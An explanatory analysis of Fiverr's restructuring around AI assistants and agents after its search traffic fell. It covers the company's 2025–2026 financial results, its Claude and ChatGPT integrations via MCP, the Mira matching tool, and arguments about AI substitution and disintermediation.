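# Fiverr's restructuring around AI agents as search traffic falls

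## Fiverr and what it announced in October 2026

Fiverr is an online marketplace where businesses buy digital services from freelancers, such as logos, product videos, translated web pages and software. The company is based in Tel Aviv, and its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Micha Kaufman, who co-founded it in 2010, is still chief executive. The name comes from its early years, when every job on the site cost five dollars. Prices have risen a good deal since, but most purchases are still small, and many are one-offs.

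Fiverr long relied on web search to bring it customers. A shop owner who needed a logo would search Google, click on a Fiverr page in the results, and perhaps place an order. On 29 October 2026, along with its third-quarter results, Fiverr said that search was sending it fewer visitors. It was therefore rebuilding the way customers find and hire freelancers around AI assistants and AI agents. AI assistants are general chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, while AI agents are models that carry out steps for a user, such as comparing freelancers and placing the order. Over the previous year, the marketplace had lost about a quarter of its buyers.

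### How the marketplace earns its money

A freelancer on Fiverr posts a listing with the service, the price and the delivery time. The buyer picks a listing and pays at once. Fiverr holds the money until the work arrives, then takes its cut and pays the freelancer. On many other freelance sites, the client posts a job and freelancers bid for it. Fiverr's fixed listings remove most of that back-and-forth, which suits small jobs that a buyer can describe in a sentence or two. For larger projects, Fiverr has added matching and management services, where software or staff help the buyer find the right person.

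Gross merchandise value, or GMV, is the total value of orders on the marketplace before Fiverr takes its share. The take rate is the share Fiverr keeps, which comes from a commission charged to the freelancer and a fee charged to the buyer. In the twelve months to September 2026 the take rate was 28.2%, so a $100 order brought Fiverr about $28 on average. Fiverr reports this as marketplace revenue.

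Fiverr reports everything else as services revenue. Part of it comes from freelancers, who can pay for advertising that moves their listings up the page or for a subscription called Seller Plus. Another part comes from AutoDS, a software business Fiverr bought in 2024 that serves people who run online shops. AutoDS has its own customers and does not depend on anyone hiring a freelancer, but advertising does indirectly, because freelancers have little reason to pay for a better position on a page that fewer buyers visit.

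An active buyer is someone who bought on the marketplace at least once in the past twelve months, and spend per buyer is the average amount an active buyer spent in that period. For the third quarter of 2025, Fiverr (2025) reported 3.3 million active buyers and an average spend of $330. At the take rate of the time, 27.6%, the average buyer generated about $91 a year in marketplace revenue.

That is not much money to spend on finding a customer. Over the same four quarters, Fiverr spent about $162 million on sales and marketing, excluding share-based pay and some other items, or $49 per active buyer. Some of that money promoted AutoDS and the other services, so the figure for the marketplace is lower, but Fiverr clearly has little room to buy more visitors through advertising. This makes organic clicks, which are visits from unpaid search results, important. Fiverr pays for search engine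 optimisation (SEO), the work of making its pages rank higher in those results, but not for each visit.

It also needs those visitors continually, because a business that has bought a logo does not need another one next month. Suppose, for illustration, that half of one year's buyers come back the next year. A marketplace with 3.3 million buyers then has to find 1.65 million new ones every year to stay the same size. If the number of new buyers halves and old ones return at the same rate, the total falls by a quarter within a year, to about 2.5 million. The total would fall by the same amount if new buyers kept arriving as before but only a quarter of old ones came back. Fiverr's count of active buyers combines new and returning buyers, which makes it hard to tell whether a decline comes from search or from AI. A loss of search traffic should show up first among new buyers, whereas customers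 who have started to do the work with AI could disappear from either group.

### The announcement of 29 October 2026

"Restructuring" here refers to changes to Fiverr's technology, not to layoffs, though the company has had those too. The word comes from PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026), which described Fiverr as "restructuring its digital architecture" in response to what its chief executive, Kaufman, described as a fundamental upheaval in internet search (PYMNTS's paraphrase).

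On a call with analysts that day, Kaufman said Fiverr had "a funnel problem, and funnels can be rebuilt", and that its freelancers were not the cause. In marketing, a funnel is the series of steps from a first visit to a paid order, with some people lost at each step. Kaufman's claim is that too few people now make that first visit. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) lists what Fiverr had already put in place: outside software can reach the marketplace directly, buyers can use Fiverr from inside Claude and ChatGPT, and an AI headhunter named Mira turns a buyer's brief into a project scope and matches the buyer with a freelancer. Management expected the pressure on traffic to last into 2027 and planned to extend Mira selectively that year instead of offering it to every customer.

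Fiverr had announced the layoffs a year earlier, in September 2025, when it said it would let about 250 people go, 30% of its staff, and return to working like a startup. Its accounts for that quarter include $3.6 million in restructuring costs. Kaufman said at the time that the "strategic restructuring" had prepared the company for "an AI-first mentality".

Reports of cuts at Fiverr that appeared in the summer of 2026 concern the same round, from September 2025. Globes' *AI layoffs mount amid software sector bloodbath* (2026), published on 23 July, mentioned the 250 Fiverr employees cut in that round alongside new cuts at two other Israeli software companies, monday.com and Wix. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026), published six days later, also dated Fiverr's cuts to September. Both articles rounded the cuts up to a third of the workforce.

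### The third quarter of 2026

Fiverr's quarterly revenue was $90.9 million, above the $80 million to $88 million it had forecast in July but down from $107.9 million a year earlier. The table compares the two quarters, with 2025 figures from Fiverr's release and 2026 figures from Edgeman's account of the call.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $107.9m | $90.9m | −15.8% |
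| Marketplace revenue | $73.6m | $55.4m | −24.7% |
| Services revenue | $34.3m | $35.5m | +3.4% |
| Active buyers (past twelve months) | 3.3m | 2.4m | −25.8% |
| Spend per buyer (past twelve months) | $330 | $373 | +12.9% |
| Take rate (past twelve months) | 27.6% | 28.2% | +0.6 points |

Almost all of the decline was in the marketplace, where revenue was $18 million lower than a year before. Services revenue grew by little more than $1 million, but its share of the total rose from 32% to 39%, mainly because the marketplace shrank. Services were also the main reason Fiverr beat its forecast. Kaufman credited AutoDS and the other e-commerce products first, and careful spending second. AutoDS had begun a campaign with a large e-commerce partner in late August, and it went better than Fiverr had expected. Because that business has nothing to do with freelancers, beating the forecast is poor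 evidence that the marketplace had begun to recover.

Fiverr was losing buyers at an increasing rate. It had 11.7% fewer buyers in September 2025 than a year earlier. The year-over-year drop reached 20.6% by the end of June 2026, according to StockStory's *Why Fiverr (FVRR) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026), and 25.8% three months later.

Spend per buyer rose by 12.9%, but this made up for well under half of the loss from a 25.8% fall in the number of buyers. GMV, the value of orders over twelve months, is the number of buyers multiplied by spend per buyer, so it fell by about 16% (0.742 × 1.129 = 0.838), from roughly $1,090 million to $910 million.

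The rise in average spending per buyer, from $330 to $373, may not mean that the remaining customers spent more, because an average also rises when small customers leave. Fiverr had about 850,000 fewer active buyers than a year before and some $176 million less in orders, or a little over $200 for each buyer lost. If the people who left had been spending about that much, their departure alone would explain the whole increase. The published figures are equally consistent with loyal customers buying more. Esti Levy-Dadon, the finance chief, attributed the fall in buyers mainly to the loss of "lower-value transactional work", meaning cheap, simple, one-off jobs, and then to pressure on traffic and demand from changes in search.

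Some direct evidence points to bigger orders. Projects worth $1,000 or more made up 16% of the value of completed projects over twelve months, up from 15% in the previous quarter. In the two strongest fields (programming and technology, and graphics and design), such projects grew by around 15% on the year. But growth of 15% in a sixth of the business adds only about two percentage points to total growth. On the July call (transcript in Fiverr, 2026), Kaufman had reported growth of 34% in programming and technology and 25% in graphics and design. If he and Levy-Dadon were using the same measure, the rate roughly halved in one quarter. Management blamed the shortage of visitors from search, which would reduce large projects as well as small ones, but AI taking on larger jobs could also explain the slowdown.

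Marketplace revenue in the table fell by 24.7% while the value of orders fell by only 16%, because the two figures cover different periods. Marketplace revenue is for July to September alone, while GMV, as calculated here, covers the twelve months from October 2025, and the earlier quarters were much better. The take rate cannot explain the gap, since Fiverr's share of each order went up. Multiplying the $910 million of GMV by the take rate gives marketplace revenue of about $257 million for the year. Subtracting the last quarter's $55.4 million leaves an average of about $67 million for each of the three quarters before it.

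The count of active buyers lags in the same way. Someone who bought a logo in November 2025 and never came back still counts as an active buyer in September 2026 and drops out only later. Since the recent quarters are the weak ones, the twelve-month figures have further to fall even if quarterly results get no worse. Four quarters at $55.4 million would add up to $222 million, 14% below the present twelve-month total.

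Profit fell more sharply than revenue. Fiverr and its investors watch adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, with certain other costs also left out. In the third quarter of 2025, Fiverr's adjusted EBITDA was $24.2 million and its net income was $5.5 million. The largest single item between the two was $11.9 million of pay in shares. For the third quarter of 2026, the company's two top officers gave different adjusted EBITDA figures on the same call. Levy-Dadon said $14.5 million and Kaufman said $14.9 million. Levy-Dadon also said this was 16% of revenue, but both figures round to 16% of the quarter's $90.9 million. Either figure is about two-fifths lower than a year earlier. Over the same period, adjusted operating expenses fell by $4.5 million, from $66.7 million to $62.2 million, while quarterly revenue fell by $17 million.

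### The forecasts for 2026

Fiverr had expected more from 2026, and around the time of the layoffs it was aiming for an adjusted EBITDA margin of 25% that year. In a February 2026 filing, Fiverr (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $430.9 million, up 10.1%, and a margin of 21.3%. But the growth came from services. In the third quarter of 2025, marketplace revenue was already down 2% from a year earlier, while services revenue was up 40%.

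Fiverr then forecast 2026 revenue of $380 million to $420 million, a fall of 3% to 12%, and adjusted EBITDA of $64 million to $80 million. The midpoints of those ranges give a margin of 18%, so the forecast was already below 25% before the summer.

On 29 July the company lowered its revenue forecast to between $356 million and $372 million, and its adjusted EBITDA forecast to between $52 million and $62 million, compared with $91.6 million in 2025. The midpoints imply an adjusted EBITDA margin of just under 16%. Second-quarter revenue fell 10% to $97.8 million, $2 million less than analysts had expected, according to Calcalist's *Fiverr shares plunge as AI disruption forces a major outlook cut* (2026).

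The reasons Kaufman gave in July differ in emphasis from those given in October. He told analysts in July that cheap, simple work was shrinking because customers were adopting AI faster. Traffic and demand had both slowed in recent weeks, and he thought that updates to large language models, the models behind the chat products, were "a contributing factor". This could mean that the new models did the freelancers' work better or that they changed how people search, but his next sentence, "We are not competing for that work", points to the first reading. On the October call, the funnel had become the main explanation, though Levy-Dadon still put the loss of low-value work first when explaining why buyers had left. The two accounts can both be true, but they lead to different expectations, because a better funnel can bring back customers who could not find Fiverr but not those who no longer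 need a freelancer.

In October Fiverr raised its forecast for the year. Habib-Valdhorn (2026) noted in *עקפה את התחזיות והעלתה את התחזית השנתית; פייבר עולה בטרום*, a report in the Hebrew edition of Globes, that the company still expected both revenue and EBITDA to shrink in 2026. Part of the increase was close to automatic, because third-quarter revenue had come in almost $7 million above the middle of the July range and that money counts towards the year's total. Fiverr also expected the AutoDS campaign to run through the fourth quarter.

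### The share price

Fiverr's market value had been falling for a year. It was $798.9 million when the company reported its third-quarter results in November 2025, according to Finviz's *Fiverr (NYSE:FVRR) Reports Q3 In Line With Expectations But Active Buyers Fall*. Just before the July results, it was $417 million. The shares then lost 19.4% in a day after Fiverr lowered its forecast, StockStory reported.

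Fiverr's shares rose only briefly after the October results. Habib-Valdhorn reported that they were up before the market opened on 29 October, but by ten o'clock in New York they had fallen 6.4% from their opening price, to $8.53 (24/7 Wall St., *Fiverr drops 6.4% after a Q3 earnings beat*, 2026). The next day they opened at $8.97 and fell to $8.34 by early afternoon (24/7 Wall St., *Fiverr Drops 7% in a Single Session to $8.34*, 2026). That evening, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fiverr Stock Drops 6.7% After Hours, Slipping to $8.37* (2026) put the company's market value at about $300.9 million, a little over a third of what it had been the previous November. On 2 November, Citigroup lowered its price target, its estimate of where the shares should trade, from $11.50 to $10.00 and kept its neutral rating (Edgeman, *Fiverr International (FVRR)*, 2026).

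Habib-Valdhorn pointed out on the morning of the results that the stock market, at these prices, valued Fiverr at less than the cash it held, and that the company had no debt. The September 2025 balance sheet gives a rough idea of the sums. Fiverr then had about $751 million in cash, bank deposits and securities, excluding the money it was holding for buyers and freelancers. It also owed $460 million, due within a year, on convertible notes, a kind of bond that the holder can exchange for shares. Repaying the notes would have left about $292 million, before any cash the business later brought in or spent.

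Taken literally, a market value below cash means that investors value the marketplace, AutoDS and everything else Fiverr runs at less than zero. That is not obviously justified for a company with positive adjusted EBITDA. But adjusted EBITDA excludes share-based pay, and shareholders cannot simply collect the cash, because management controls it and may spend it on rebuilding a business that keeps shrinking.

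## Fiverr's case: customers stopped arriving through search, and AI agents can bring them

Kaufman responds to such a low valuation by arguing that the marketplace still works but fewer people reach it. "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem," he said on the October call, according to Edgeman. He says the freelancers are still there and large projects are still growing, so Fiverr needs new ways to bring in customers, which he expects AI assistants and agents to provide.

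### Why visits fell, according to Fiverr

On the July call, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked Kaufman how the new language models were affecting Fiverr. According to Fiverr's transcript, Kaufman talked mostly about Google, which had built its Gemini model into its search engine. He said Fiverr's traffic used to come only from search, then came from language models as well, and now comes from "hybrids of LLMs and traditional search", which send fewer people. His prepared remarks that day had suggested that AI was taking over the work, but here he was already arguing that fewer customers were reaching Fiverr through search.

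A shop owner who asks Google what a logo should cost may now see an AI-written answer above the links. If the answer is good enough, the owner has no reason to click the links. Fiverr's page can rank as high as before and still get fewer visits, so more search engine optimisation would not necessarily help.

In October Kaufman said that organic clicks were falling across the web, not only at Fiverr, and that companies relying on conventional search were paying more for each new customer. Losing free clicks raises the average cost of a new customer even if advertising prices stay the same. A company that gets half its new customers free from search and pays $40 in advertising for each of the others spends an average of $20 per customer. If the free ones disappear, the average rises to $40. Companies that have lost free visitors may also bid against each other for the same advertisements, which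 pushes the price up further.

Fiverr's own figures on this stop in 2025. In its Q4 shareholder letter, published in February 2026, Fiverr said it had earned back its marketing spending on new buyers in under six months. Edgeman's account of the October call includes no newer figure for Fiverr, only Kaufman's general remark.

The speed of the decline supports Kaufman's explanation. The slowdown reported in July had begun only weeks before, and Levy-Dadon said it affected the entire marketplace. Customers who learn to do a job with AI would probably leave gradually, and sooner for some kinds of work than for others, while a change to Google's results page could reduce visits to every category at once. But a much better AI model can also change people's habits within weeks, and Fiverr's figures for the previous twelve months differed by type of work. Transactions fell most in writing and translation,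 which language models do well, dropping more than 24%.

Kaufman argues that talent is not the problem because freelancers adapt quickly. In an interview with the investment firm Avory & Co., he said Fiverr could spot a new kind of service, recruit people who offer it and make the first sales in about two weeks. On the July call he reported that demand for AI-made video ads styled like ordinary customers' posts had risen 265%. When Nat Schindler of Scotiabank asked on that call whether adaptability would be enough if the models kept improving, Kaufman answered that demand for old skills was shrinking faster than businesses could work out which new ones they needed. He compared this to the years when companies still thought a website was optional.

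That answer is plausible, but it describes a shortage of demand. A business that does not yet know it needs an AI specialist will not search for one, however many ways there are to reach Fiverr.

Repeat customers are another problem for the funnel argument. Kaufman told Avory & Co. that more than 60% of Fiverr's revenue came from repeat business. If the same was true of the marketplace, and its regular customers had kept spending as before, the whole 24.7% fall in marketplace revenue would have come from the other 40%, and revenue from new customers would have fallen by about 62% in a year (24.7 ÷ 40). More likely, regular customers also bought less. Some of that fits Kaufman's account, because people who know Fiverr may still return to it through Google, and because fewer new customers last year would mean fewer regular customers this year. Fiverr had already said in its February letter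 that its recent groups of new buyers were smaller than earlier ones.

Fiverr also lost some visitors by choice. Levy-Dadon said in July that the company adjusted its marketing spending when traffic fell, and in October she listed marketing among the largest savings. The plan in the February letter "intentionally deprioritizes incremental optimization of low-end transactions". Kaufman had gone further in the interview with Avory & Co., saying "All of this is by design" about the trends in spending and in the number of buyers.

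### A plan older than the explanation

Fiverr had spent a year preparing most of what it presented in October. In the November call *FVRR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Kaufman said the company would put its catalogue into "native AI channels" and invest in generative engine optimisation, the AI counterpart of SEO, which adapts pages so that models find and mention them. It would also replace traditional search on the site with "agentic matching", where software acts more like a recruiter. He already said then that prompts were supplementing or replacing search, but he presented this as an opportunity, because a prompt reveals more about what a customer needs than a few search words do.

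What changed over the year was the reason Fiverr gave for weak sales.

| | Finding customers | Matching them with freelancers | Main reasons given for weak marketplace sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Catalogue in AI channels | "Agentic matching" | Uncertain economy, weak small-business demand |
| February 2026 | At least one proven AI channel | New matching infrastructure | Small-business sentiment, little freelance hiring |
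| July 2026 | Better onboarding, TikTok Shop campaign | Knowledge graph, new matching model | AI adoption, falling traffic and demand |
| October 2026 | Claude, ChatGPT, APIs, command line | Mira | Less low-value work, changes in search |

The latest explanation may still be right, since Google's results changed during the year and a company can build a useful product before it understands why it needs one. But Fiverr did not design the system in response to a measured loss of search traffic, and it has now presented the same plan as the answer to three different problems.

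Fiverr's timetable has also changed. In February the company expected "measurable signals of progress" within four to six quarters, including at least one AI channel that contributed meaningful GMV. In July Levy-Dadon said the plan would take at least six quarters to have a meaningful effect on the company's finances, which means the end of 2027 or later. The targets differ, since signals of progress can come well before revenue. Calcalist called six quarters an unusually long transition for a public company and pointed out that the AI models disrupting Fiverr would improve in the meantime.

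Fiverr's July plan was to move towards larger projects, improve matching, take a bigger role in managing the work after an order, and find new sources of customers. For matching, it was building on what it calls a knowledge graph, a database that links clients, freelancers, project scopes and orders. A model can learn from such links, for example, which illustrators have finished children's books for first-time authors without a dispute.

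Kaufman gave early test results for several of these projects. Fiverr had examined more than 450 cases in which a freelancer's skills did not fit what the client had asked for in conversation, and a new tool that extracts skills resolved up to 58% of them. A new matching model lowered cancellations by 7% compared with the existing one. A system that rates the quality of work covered more than 84% of completed projects with up to 91% precision. Precision normally means the share of positive results that are correct, but Kaufman did not say what counted as positive.

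He gave inconsistent explanations for an 8% rise in the share of new customers who bought something. In his prepared remarks, he credited tests of a system that collects information about a business when it signs up. When an analyst asked about progress, he credited the TikTok campaign.

Levy-Dadon said in July that Fiverr was protecting its research and development budget because the plan depended on it. Three months later she named research and development and marketing as the sources of the largest savings. Some of the savings may come from the 2025 layoffs, and a smaller team with AI tools may get as much done. But Fiverr is now spending less on the two activities the rebuilding needs most.

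### From a prompt to an order

Suppose the owner of a small candle shop wants a 30-second product video for at most $400, within two weeks, and uses Claude. The owner must first connect Claude to Fiverr. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins*, the directory of outside services for Claude, lists Fiverr with the description "Find and hire freelancers". According to Anthropic's *Discover tools that work with Claude*, the user clicks "Connect" and signs in to the service. Fiverr also advertises the connection on its own site, where by late November 2026 the top menu had an item called "Connect to your AI", visible for example on the profile of gennai, a seller of *Realtime VFX and shaders for Godot 4 and Unity*.

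The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI assistant use an outside service's functions and data. The service runs an MCP server, a program that gives the assistant a list of functions, called tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a set of inputs, such as a category or a maximum price.

When the shop owner types the request, Claude receives it with the tool descriptions. Claude selects a suitable tool and fills in the inputs, which here might be product video, $400 and 14 days. The Claude app sends this call to Fiverr's server, which searches the catalogue and returns listings as structured data. Claude turns these into a shortlist with a sentence or two on each freelancer. The owner can then ask for someone cheaper or someone who has filmed candles before, and Claude makes another call.

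Fiverr has published little about its own tools, so the details of this example are partly guesswork. For comparison, Anthropic's *Thumbtack* page lists four such tools for Thumbtack, a marketplace for local tradespeople. They search for professionals, filter the results, fetch reviews and recommend categories. Judging by their names, none of them books or pays anyone.

Fiverr's catalogue should suit this kind of search. Kaufman told Avory & Co. that the founding idea was to treat a service as a product, with defined listings in what became almost 800 categories. Software can easily compare such listings, whereas on a site where freelancers bid, there is often no price until someone replies. Upwork, Fiverr's larger rival, has a ChatGPT app that drafts a job post, helps the client fill in the budget and timeline, and publishes the post once the client confirms. The client can then invite freelancers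 through the app. For the candle video, Fiverr could in principle return firm prices in one step. This advantage shrinks as Fiverr moves towards large custom projects, which also need a conversation before anyone can set a price.

Fiverr has not said publicly how it chooses the freelancers on the shortlist. Upwork says its Claude integration looks for people with public profiles and strong signals of reputation, including a Job Success Score of 90% or more. Fiverr also has not said whether freelancers who pay for advertising appear higher in an assistant's results, as they do on its site. Their placement affects both fairness and Fiverr's revenue, because advertising that has no effect inside Claude loses value as searches move there.

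After the shortlist, the shop owner will probably want to ask a freelancer a few questions, then place the order and pay. It is unclear how much of this happens in the chat rather than on Fiverr's site. Kaufman said that Fiverr's economic model stays the same for these integrations, so an order that begins in Claude should earn Fiverr its usual commission and buyer's fee. He also said that language models send fewer visitors than search did, but that these visitors have a clearer idea of what they want. The shop owner, for example, has already settled the length, budget and deadline before reaching a freelancer. Sales to first-time buyers from AI channels grew by about 64% in the third quarter, though Edgeman gives no starting figure.

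### Access for other software

Fiverr has also opened public application programming interfaces (APIs) and command-line tools for software that works more independently than Claude and ChatGPT, which have a person in the conversation. An API lets a programmer build Fiverr's functions into another product. For example, a company that sells website software could add a button that finds a designer for a customer who gets stuck, so the customer would not need to search for Fiverr.

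Command-line tools do similar things through typed commands, which suits coding agents because they already do much of their work that way. An agent that translates a shop's website into Japanese could search for a native speaker to check the text, save the candidates to a file and ask its user to approve one. On a web page, the same agent would have to work through menus and buttons designed for people, and a small layout change could stop it.

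An agent that can place orders also needs spending limits and a way to check whether the work is going well. Part of the July plan addresses the second need. Kaufman said Fiverr's project-tracking system would supply the infrastructure to connect the marketplace with "advanced agentic business workflows". Fiverr has said less about spending limits or who is responsible if an agent orders the wrong thing.

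Fiverr's API documentation was thin in July 2026. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues companies' public interfaces, listed two machine-readable files for Fiverr that month and described what the company offered as "mostly links". Fiverr may well have published more by October, when Kaufman announced the APIs.

Many people will ask an assistant for help without connecting it to any other service. For models that only read the web, Fiverr publishes a short guide to its site, last updated on 9 July 2026. The guide explains how the catalogue's addresses work, so that a model can find the page for a category or skill. Fiverr also uses it to ask models to avoid search results and pages that require a login, and to emphasise its fast delivery, flexible ways of hiring and large number of freelancers. The companies that build the models decide whether they emphasise these points.

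### Mira

The integrations are supposed to bring more people to Fiverr, and Mira, the AI headhunter, to increase what Fiverr earns from them. Like Dynamic Matching, an older Fiverr service, Mira starts from a brief the buyer submits.

Mira could increase orders by helping buyers describe what they need. A buyer who would otherwise search for "logo" and buy only a logo may, after telling Mira about a new brand of candles, find that the project also needs labels, packaging and print-ready files, and may give all of it to one designer. A clearer scope should also mean fewer disputes about what the price included.

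Kaufman reported in October that introductions through Mira lead to orders as often as ordinary Fiverr conversations do, that the median order is five times larger, and that cancellations on first-time matches are about a quarter lower. The drop in cancellations is more impressive if larger orders are normally cancelled more often, but its direct effect on sales is small. If 12% of orders were normally cancelled, a quarter fewer cancellations would raise the number of completed orders from 88 to 91 in every hundred.

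The difference in order size matters much more. Suppose Fiverr loses 30% of its visits, and a share *s* of the remaining visitors use Mira. They order as often as other visitors, but each order is worth five times as much. Compared with sales before the loss, sales are now

0.7 × [(1 − *s*) + 5*s*] = 0.7(1 + 4*s*).

Sales return to their old level when this equals 1, which happens when *s* is about 11%. For example, if 1,000 visitors used to place 30 orders of $100, sales were $3,000, and with 700 visitors they fall to $2,100. If 75 of the 700 use Mira and order as often as the others but spend $500 an order, sales return to about $3,000. On these assumptions, Fiverr could make up for a 30% loss of traffic if about one in nine of the remaining visitors used Mira.

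The calculation treats a median as if it were an average. The median is the middle order when orders are ranked by size, while total sales depend on the average. Suppose five ordinary orders are worth $20, $30, $50, $80 and $1,000, and five Mira orders are worth $150, $200, $250, $300 and $400. Mira's median is five times higher, $250 against $50, but its average is only 10% higher, $260 against $236. Fiverr could then send every visitor through Mira and still have only 77% of its former sales. Fiverr has not released the real averages, which could differ by more than a factor of five or by much less. If Mira doubled the average order, 43% of visitors would have to use it to restore former sales.

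Kaufman's comparison also covers only people who have been introduced to a freelancer, while the calculation counts all visitors. Some people will give up while describing their project to Mira. If Mira users were half as likely as other visitors to start talking to a freelancer, the required share would rise from 11% to 29%.

The most serious problem is that buyers with bigger projects may be more likely to choose Mira. Someone planning a $2,000 website has much more use for a headhunter than someone paying $20 to have the background removed from a photograph. Dynamic Matching already showed this pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, 15% of its briefs had budgets above $1,000, while Fiverr's average buyer spent $330 a year. If the 11% who use Mira would have placed orders four times the usual size without it, then Mira has increased their spending by a quarter, and total sales recover from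 70% of the old level to about 76%.

Fiverr could find out by offering Mira to a random half of visitors when they begin to describe a project and showing the rest the ordinary search page. Both groups would then contain about the same number of people with large projects. Fiverr would compare the value of completed orders per visitor, including visitors who ignored Mira or gave up halfway. Following both groups for several months would show whether a good first match also brings customers back.

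Such a test is harder to run in a marketplace because both groups hire from the same freelancers. If buyers using Mira book up the best freelancers, buyers in the other group get worse matches, and Mira looks better than it would if everyone used it. Fiverr could reduce this problem by randomly choosing whole categories in which to turn Mira on, so that it might be available for video editing but not illustration.

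The selective expansion planned for 2027 would be a good opportunity to test whether Mira makes orders larger, provided Fiverr chooses at random among the customers it considers suitable. If it gives Mira to those it expects to spend the most, their orders will again be large and nobody will know whether Mira was the reason. Even a proper experiment would only cover people who had already reached Fiverr, so it could not show whether AI assistants will send enough customers.

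## The opposing case: AI is taking the work, the customer, or both

Some people may never look for a freelancer because ChatGPT has already made their logo, and no test of Mira can measure how many. If there are many, Fiverr could regain all its visitors and still not regain the orders. Or people may keep hiring freelancers but let an AI assistant choose them, which would make Fiverr one supplier among several. The decline may instead have ordinary causes, such as the end of the pandemic boom, and AI may just be a convenient thing to blame.

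### AI does the work

A café owner who wanted a menu in Spanish might once have paid a translator on Fiverr $20. Now the owner can paste the menu into ChatGPT and get a usable translation within a minute. This is an example of substitution, in which a buyer uses AI to do a job instead of hiring a freelancer.

Nat Schindler, the Scotiabank analyst, made this case to Kaufman on the July call. According to Fiverr's transcript, he began with the company's old defence, that freelancers adapt faster than anyone else in the economy and a marketplace can sell whatever service they move into. Schindler called that "a really compelling argument", but thought a February release of Claude had been a turning point. He said people were now getting more done "without touching these freelancers", and he believed this was why revenue was falling so fast. He expected there could be more such releases during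 the six quarters Fiverr wanted for its transition.

Calcalist explained the second-quarter results in the same way, attributing the decline mainly to basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming, where customers were turning to AI tools. Globes described Fiverr as one of the most prominent victims of investors' gloom about software companies, though this reflects what investors believe rather than what buyers do.

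Fiverr agrees with much of this. It opened its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) by blaming its results on a decline in "high-volume, low-value, transactional work" as customers adopted AI. In that day's results release, Kaufman said that AI "absorbs" such tasks while creating a need for longer projects (Fiverr, 2026). In October, Levy-Dadon still put the loss of cheap work ahead of the fall in search traffic.

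Kaufman told analysts that Fiverr was not competing for low-value work, but by his own definition that category made up 85% of the marketplace by value. He said in July that projects of $1,000 or more made up 15% of the value of completed projects, and he called everything else "the transactional base". Levy-Dadon said this base was shrinking faster than the large projects were growing. Over twelve months, the number of transactions had fallen by 10% or more across most projects under $1,000. AI has certainly not taken all of that work, since a $900 website is a very different job from a $20 translation.

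Stefanos Crist of Needham, an investment bank, asked how large the share of $1,000 projects would have to be before their growth made up for the losses elsewhere. Levy-Dadon did not give a number. The October figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that all projects of $1,000 or more grew by 15% over the year, as those in the two strongest fields did, and that they now account for 16% of the $910 million in GMV. Smaller projects must then have fallen by about 21%. If both rates continued, GMV would stop shrinking when large projects reached a share *h* at which

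0.15*h* = 0.21(1 − *h*),

which gives *h* ≈ 58%. Getting there from 16% would take a little over five years, and by then GMV would be down to about $530 million. The estimate flatters Fiverr by applying the growth rate of its best fields to all large projects. It may also be too gloomy, because the jobs AI does well could run out, leaving small jobs for which people still want a person.

Large projects rarely fit into a single listing, so Schindler asked whether the company was turning into a staffing firm, which supplies people instead of finished work. Kaufman said no, and that Fiverr would stay focused on outcomes. It would help a client define the job, find one or more freelancers for it, and take a bigger part in its delivery.

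### Kaufman's message to his staff, and his answer to substitution

In April 2025, more than a year before he blamed AI for weak results, Kaufman told some 700 employees that it was coming for their jobs and his own. He then published the message on social media, according to ITPro's *‘AI is coming for your jobs. It’s coming for my job too’*. Marketplace's *Fiverr CEO Micha Kaufman explains why everyone needs to upskill with AI* (2025) quotes part of his list of people at risk, which included programmers, designers and product managers. Kaufman also wrote that it made no sense to hire more people until Fiverr had learned to do more with those it had, according to Fortune (2025).

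The message was about Fiverr's own employees, so it was not a forecast for the marketplace. But programming and design are also two of the main services Fiverr sells, and if AI threatens the designers Fiverr employs, it probably also threatens the freelance designers on its site.

Kaufman later published a more hopeful post, which CTech's *AI is coming for your job* called a notable change in tone. He gave a fuller answer in the summer of 2026 to the podcast host Mickey Haslavsky. Haslavsky (2026) wrote in *מנכ״ל Fiverr*, a partner article on the Forbes Israel website, that Kaufman had written the message in nine minutes, without AI, and meant it as a shout to people standing in front of a moving car. Haslavsky also wrote that the message was followed by a reorganisation, not a wave of layoffs, but Fiverr let 30% of its staff go five months later.

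In that interview, Kaufman argued that AI lets anyone make a passable logo, and lets someone with no technical background build a prototype, without lowering the quality of the best work. Because everyone has the same tools, he argued, the advantage goes to people with experience, taste and judgment, just as two owners of Photoshop can produce very different work.

This may well be true of the best designers, but most of Fiverr's orders are for work much closer to the low end. A café owner who wants an acceptable logo does not need the best design, and a free logo can replace a $20 order even if it is much worse than a $2,000 one. The argument helps Fiverr only if enough customers can see the difference and want to pay for it.

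Kaufman also says AI creates new work for freelancers. He told analysts in July that searches on Fiverr for AI voice agents had risen 49%, and searches for AI mobile app development 92%. He gave the example of a distributor that had hired a team of freelancers to build its entire wholesale inventory and logistics system. Searches may not lead to orders, though, and without starting figures, the increases could represent very little money. Upwork (2026) reported that its clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter, up 55%, or about $40 million, from a year earlier. So the new work exists, at least on Upwork, where the average client spends far more than on Fiverr.

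### An assistant chooses the freelancer

Fiverr could lose customers even if AI replaced no designers. Disintermediation occurs when buyers and sellers bypass a marketplace, either by dealing directly or by using another intermediary. Here, an AI assistant would be the new intermediary, and Fiverr's own integrations could help it replace Fiverr.

Part of the reason is that Fiverr learns less about customers who start in Claude. When the owner of the candle shop searched Google for a product video and clicked on Fiverr, Google saw only a few words, while Fiverr saw which listings the owner opened, the price filter and the messages to freelancers. When the owner starts in Claude, they discuss style, budget and deadline at length there, and Fiverr may receive only a category, a maximum price and a number of days. Fiverr's matching models then have less to learn from, and Mira has less to do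 because Claude has already turned a vague wish into a project scope.

Fiverr also loses control of ranking. It decides which freelancers come first on its own pages, but in a chat it sends back a list and the assistant decides what to show and recommend. The assistant can also query other marketplaces, such as Upwork, which launched its own MCP server in August 2026. An owner who has connected both could compare them side by side, perhaps finding the same video maker on each at a different price. The owner then has little reason to care which marketplace supplies the freelancer, and the two have to compete on price and fees.

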